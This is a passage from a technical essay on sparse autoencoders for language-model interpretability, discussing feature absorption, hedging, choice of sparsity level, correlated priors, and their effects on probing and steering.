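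The random baseline is also weak. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the new latents and ordinary drift in the old ones may both tend towards the same directions even without hedging. The highest L0 tested was about 200, near the level that suited larger SAEs at this layer, so the range may not have included an SAE with a clearly sufficient L0.

### When one feature implies another

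Feature absorption requires an extreme kind of dependence, in which one feature is never active without another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated absorption with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them.

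In the next setup, the second feature (the child) could fire only when the first (its parent) was active. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent came to point along the sum of both directions. The two independent features were unaffected. A user who looked only at where the parent's latent fired would see examples of the right concept, but not that the latent missed every input containing the child.

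The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. The parent is active alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, so the correct code has an average L1 norm of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, a single latent of strength √2 represents the pair, and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so the absorbed one has the lower loss for any positive λ, including the 0.00003 used in the experiment.

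A BatchTopK SAE with K set to the true L0 would not benefit from representing a parent and child feature with one latent, because both latents could be active at once. In practice, an SAE that leaves out many features could use the spare latent for one of them, so it probably still benefits from combining the parent and child.

To prevent absorption, the trainer must do more than drop the independence assumption and must also specify that features form hierarchies. The independence prior favors the absorbed code because it makes two active latents less likely than one. A prior specifying that the child implies the parent would rule that code out. But suppose the SAE had to learn the dependence from data. With the correct dictionary, no latents are active on 75% of inputs, only the parent's latent is active on 20%, and both are active on 5%. With the absorbed dictionary, none are active on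 75%, only the parent's latent is active on 20%, and only the child's is active on 5%. A flexible prior could fit either set of frequencies equally well.

Chanin and colleagues studied latents that detect a word's first letter in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for "short" fired instead. This second latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

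To check whether the language model used the "starts with S" direction in the "short" latent, researchers switched off that latent and measured how well the model could still name the first letter. Switching off any other latent had a much smaller effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. This is strong evidence that the first-letter information had moved to the "short" latent and that the model was using it there.

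"A is for Absorption" found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs it tested, including some trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common at low L0, so setting L0 too low makes it worse, but no choice of L0 or SAE size removed it. The paper's count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces them.

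### Dependent features can still be identifiable

Features don't have to be independent to be recoverable, despite hedging and absorption. The uniqueness results of Garfinkle and Hillar and of Peng and colleagues require varied combinations of active features but not independence. In the five-feature model with ρ = −0.4, f₀ still occurs with any given other feature on 6.4% of inputs, so the correlation makes some combinations rarer without removing any pair. A strict hierarchy does remove combinations, because the child never appears without its parent, so results that require every combination don't cover it.

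Some other sparse models are identifiable with dependent factors for a different reason. Suppose people's ratings of films depend on their tastes for various genres, and each film belongs to only a few genres. If two films are pure comedies and two are pure thrillers, we can write

x₁ = z₁ + noise, x₂ = z₁ + noise, x₃ = z₂ + noise, x₄ = z₂ + noise

where z₁ and z₂ are the tastes for comedy and thrillers. If the noise is independent, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is the variance of z₁, and the covariance of x₁ and x₃ is the covariance of the two tastes. The data reveal how strongly the tastes are correlated, so nobody has to assume that they are independent.

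In the film model, the mapping from factors to observations is sparse because each film depends on few genres. The code need not be sparse, since one person may have strong tastes in every genre. An SAE has the opposite arrangement, with few latents active on each token but dictionary directions that generally spread over most coordinates of the activation. The rating of a pure comedy depends only on a person's taste for comedy, whereas an activation coordinate usually depends on more than one feature. The film model therefore shows that independence isn't necessary in general, but it doesn't provide a method for SAEs.

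### Priors with built-in correlations

A more direct approach is to put correlations into the prior over codes. In toy tests from 2025, researchers replaced the L1 penalty with a Gaussian prior, z ~ N(0, Σ), whose covariance matrix Σ can represent correlated latents. They compared models using this prior with an ordinary SAE on 10,000 activations generated from correlated factors.

| Synthetic data | Squared error and active latents, SAE | Squared error and active latents, Gaussian prior |
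|---|---|---|
| three factors with correlations of 0.8 | 0.025, 10 of 32 | 0.018, 14 of 32 |
| three factors with correlations of −0.8 | 0.030, 10 of 32 | 0.022, 13 of 32 |
| random correlations among all factors | 0.032, 12 of 32 | 0.025, 15 of 32 |

The Gaussian models had lower errors but also used more latents, and extra latents usually reduce the error whatever the prior is. The published numbers don't separate the effect of the correlations from the effect of using a Gaussian prior, and they don't measure how closely the learned directions match the true ones. The numbers are therefore very weak evidence that a correlated prior finds better features.

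Under a Gaussian prior with equal variances, the true directions and rotated ones fit the activations equally well. Learning the covariance Σ makes this worse, because replacing the codes z with Az, the dictionary D with DA⁻¹, and Σ with AΣAᵀ leaves the distribution of the activations unchanged for any invertible matrix A, not just a rotation. A useful correlated prior would have to keep something non-Gaussian, such as exact zeros, and describe which latents tend to be zero together.

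### Finding and repairing each error

Reconstruction error can't be used to detect any of these problems. When L0 is too low or there are too few latents, a dictionary with mixed latents has a lower error than the correct one. A dictionary with feature absorption has the same error as the correct one but uses fewer active latents, so it looks better on a plot of error against L0.

| Problem | Test that can reveal it | Main repair | Drawback of the repair |
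|---|---|---|---|
| L0 too low | a sweep, using c_dec and probing | raise L0 | too high an L0 permits other wrong dictionaries |
| Hedging | add latents and check whether the old ones change | use more latents | absorption becomes more common |
| Absorption | compare latents with labelled concepts | use nested levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE | hedging becomes worse in the small inner levels |

The overlap measure c_dec probably can't distinguish between a low L0, a shortage of latents, and absorption, because in each case a common feature leaks into many latents and makes them more alike. In the four-feature experiment, for example, the parent and child features are perpendicular, but their latents would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 after absorption.

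The sparsity level is much easier to change. It is usually a single number, and a trainer can try several values without altering the method. An older form of sparse coding illustrates the contrast. Xing, Xie and Zhong (2021), in *Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model*, choose d, the largest number of dictionary directions that a signal may use, by minimising the Bayesian information criterion:

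BIC(d) = −2ℓ + q log(nm)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model, q is its number of parameters, and there are n signals with m coordinates each. The algorithm starts at d = 1 and stops once the criterion rises. It chose d = 5 for a set of brain scans and d = 2 for gene activity in a breast cancer sample.

To handle correlation, Xing and colleagues had to change the model. They replaced independent noise with noise whose covariance depends on the distance between two points, and the algorithm also had to estimate that covariance. In simulations with spatially correlated noise, the new model recovered the dictionary more accurately than their simpler one. But this correlation is between neighbouring coordinates of the signal, not between latents. The result therefore shows that correlation needs a different kind of fix, but not how much a correlated prior would help an SAE.

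Some repairs for dependence consist of tuning a number. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds part of a child feature to its parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts part of it. They tried to balance the two in a Matryoshka SAE by multiplying the inner level's loss by a weight β. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, β = 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. When the three children had firing probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50% given the parent, no single weight suited all of them.

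On Gemma 2 2B, giving each level of a Matryoshka SAE 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level improved results on probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. Chanin's later audit found targeted probe perturbation unfit for use, so the evidence for this weighting comes mainly from the other two measures.

Other researchers change the loss or the encoder, which a sparsity sweep doesn't require. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption arise because training optimises each sample separately and so assigns latents inconsistently. They propose adding a penalty that links samples. Temporal Feature Analysis changes both the loss and the encoder to account for dependence between tokens.

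### Effects on probing and steering

Researchers use SAE latents to detect concepts and to steer a model's output by adding a latent's direction to the activations. Latents that mix features should do more harm in steering than in detection. Suppose a latent has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with each of 100 perpendicular features that it shouldn't contain. These make up 100 × 0.05² = 25% of its squared length. On a token where three of the unwanted features are active at strength 1, they change the latent's measured value by only 0.15, compared with 0.87 from the right feature. Steering with a strength of 10 adds each of the 100 unwanted features at strength 0.5.

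Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly argue that steering with a mixed latent can activate a combination of features that never occurs in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. If the latent contains a negative amount of a feature, steering pushes the model in the opposite direction, which may not correspond to any concept.

Absorption should affect detection more than steering. The latent for "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short", but in the toy model such a latent's dictionary direction remains correct, so adding it would still add the right feature. Removing a concept would be less reliable. Switching off the "starts with S" latent on "short" does nothing, because it is already inactive there and another latent carries the information.

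The best L0 for detection also depends on what a latent detects. Chanin and colleagues found that single latents for detecting a word's first letter worked best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the roughly 200 that worked best for probing on a wide range of concepts. At low L0, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Raising L0 made them miss fewer of the right words but fire more often on wrong ones. The researchers warn against reading an optimal L0 from these results, because the letters differ from one another.

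On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering and concept detection, SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 helps explain the poor steering, but they ran no steering experiments. A year earlier, *Feature Hedging* suggested that hedging might be one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than simpler methods. Both could be partly right, and the benchmark result can't distinguish them. A better test would be to steer with SAEs that differ only in L0, then with SAEs that differ only in their number of latents, and see which change does more to narrow the gap with the baselines.

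### The best case for each ranking

The best reason to worry more about the sparsity level is that correlated features did no damage in synthetic experiments where the SAE had a suitable level and enough latents. This was true with two features, five features, and 50 randomly correlated features. In the 50-feature model, too low an L0 affected every latent, and an SAE whose L0 started too low didn't fully recover. Too high an L0 can also lead to wrong directions, even when the features are uncorrelated. If most public SAEs have too low an L0, their trainers could improve them by raising that one setting.

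One could still argue that the independence assumption does more harm. These experiments gave the SAE a latent for every feature and included no strict hierarchies, but real SAEs probably have too few latents, and language is full of hierarchies. Absorption also appeared in every SAE tested, whatever its L0. If features were independent, a low L0 would only leave features out. Across tokens, no single sparsity setting can separate a weak but persistent feature from brief noise of the same size.

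These arguments measure harm differently. Supporters of the first ranking look at how much a trainer could gain by changing L0, while supporters of the second look at the errors that would remain at the best L0. Hedging doesn't clearly support either ranking, because it occurs only when features are correlated and the SAE has too few latents, and a better prior over codes wouldn't prevent it.

Nobody has yet compared the two errors on one scale. An experimenter could do so by training two kinds of SAE on the same synthetic data across a range of L0 values: an ordinary SAE, with the usual independence prior, and an SAE whose prior matches the known dependence between features. Each SAE's score would be the average cosine similarity between its latents and the true features. The harm from a wrong sparsity level is how much the ordinary SAE's score falls when its L0 moves from the best value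 to a typical one. The harm from assuming independence is how far the ordinary SAE's best score falls below that of the SAE with the matching prior.

The difficult part of the experiment is building the matching prior. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, and therefore about 134 million pairs, as well as hierarchies. The experiment could start with the five-feature model, which has only ten pairs. It would also need versions with fewer latents than features and with a parent and child feature, to cover the conditions that favour the second ranking. Including the assumption that tokens are independent would require text-like sequences, which the existing synthetic benchmarks described here lack because they generate each activation separately.
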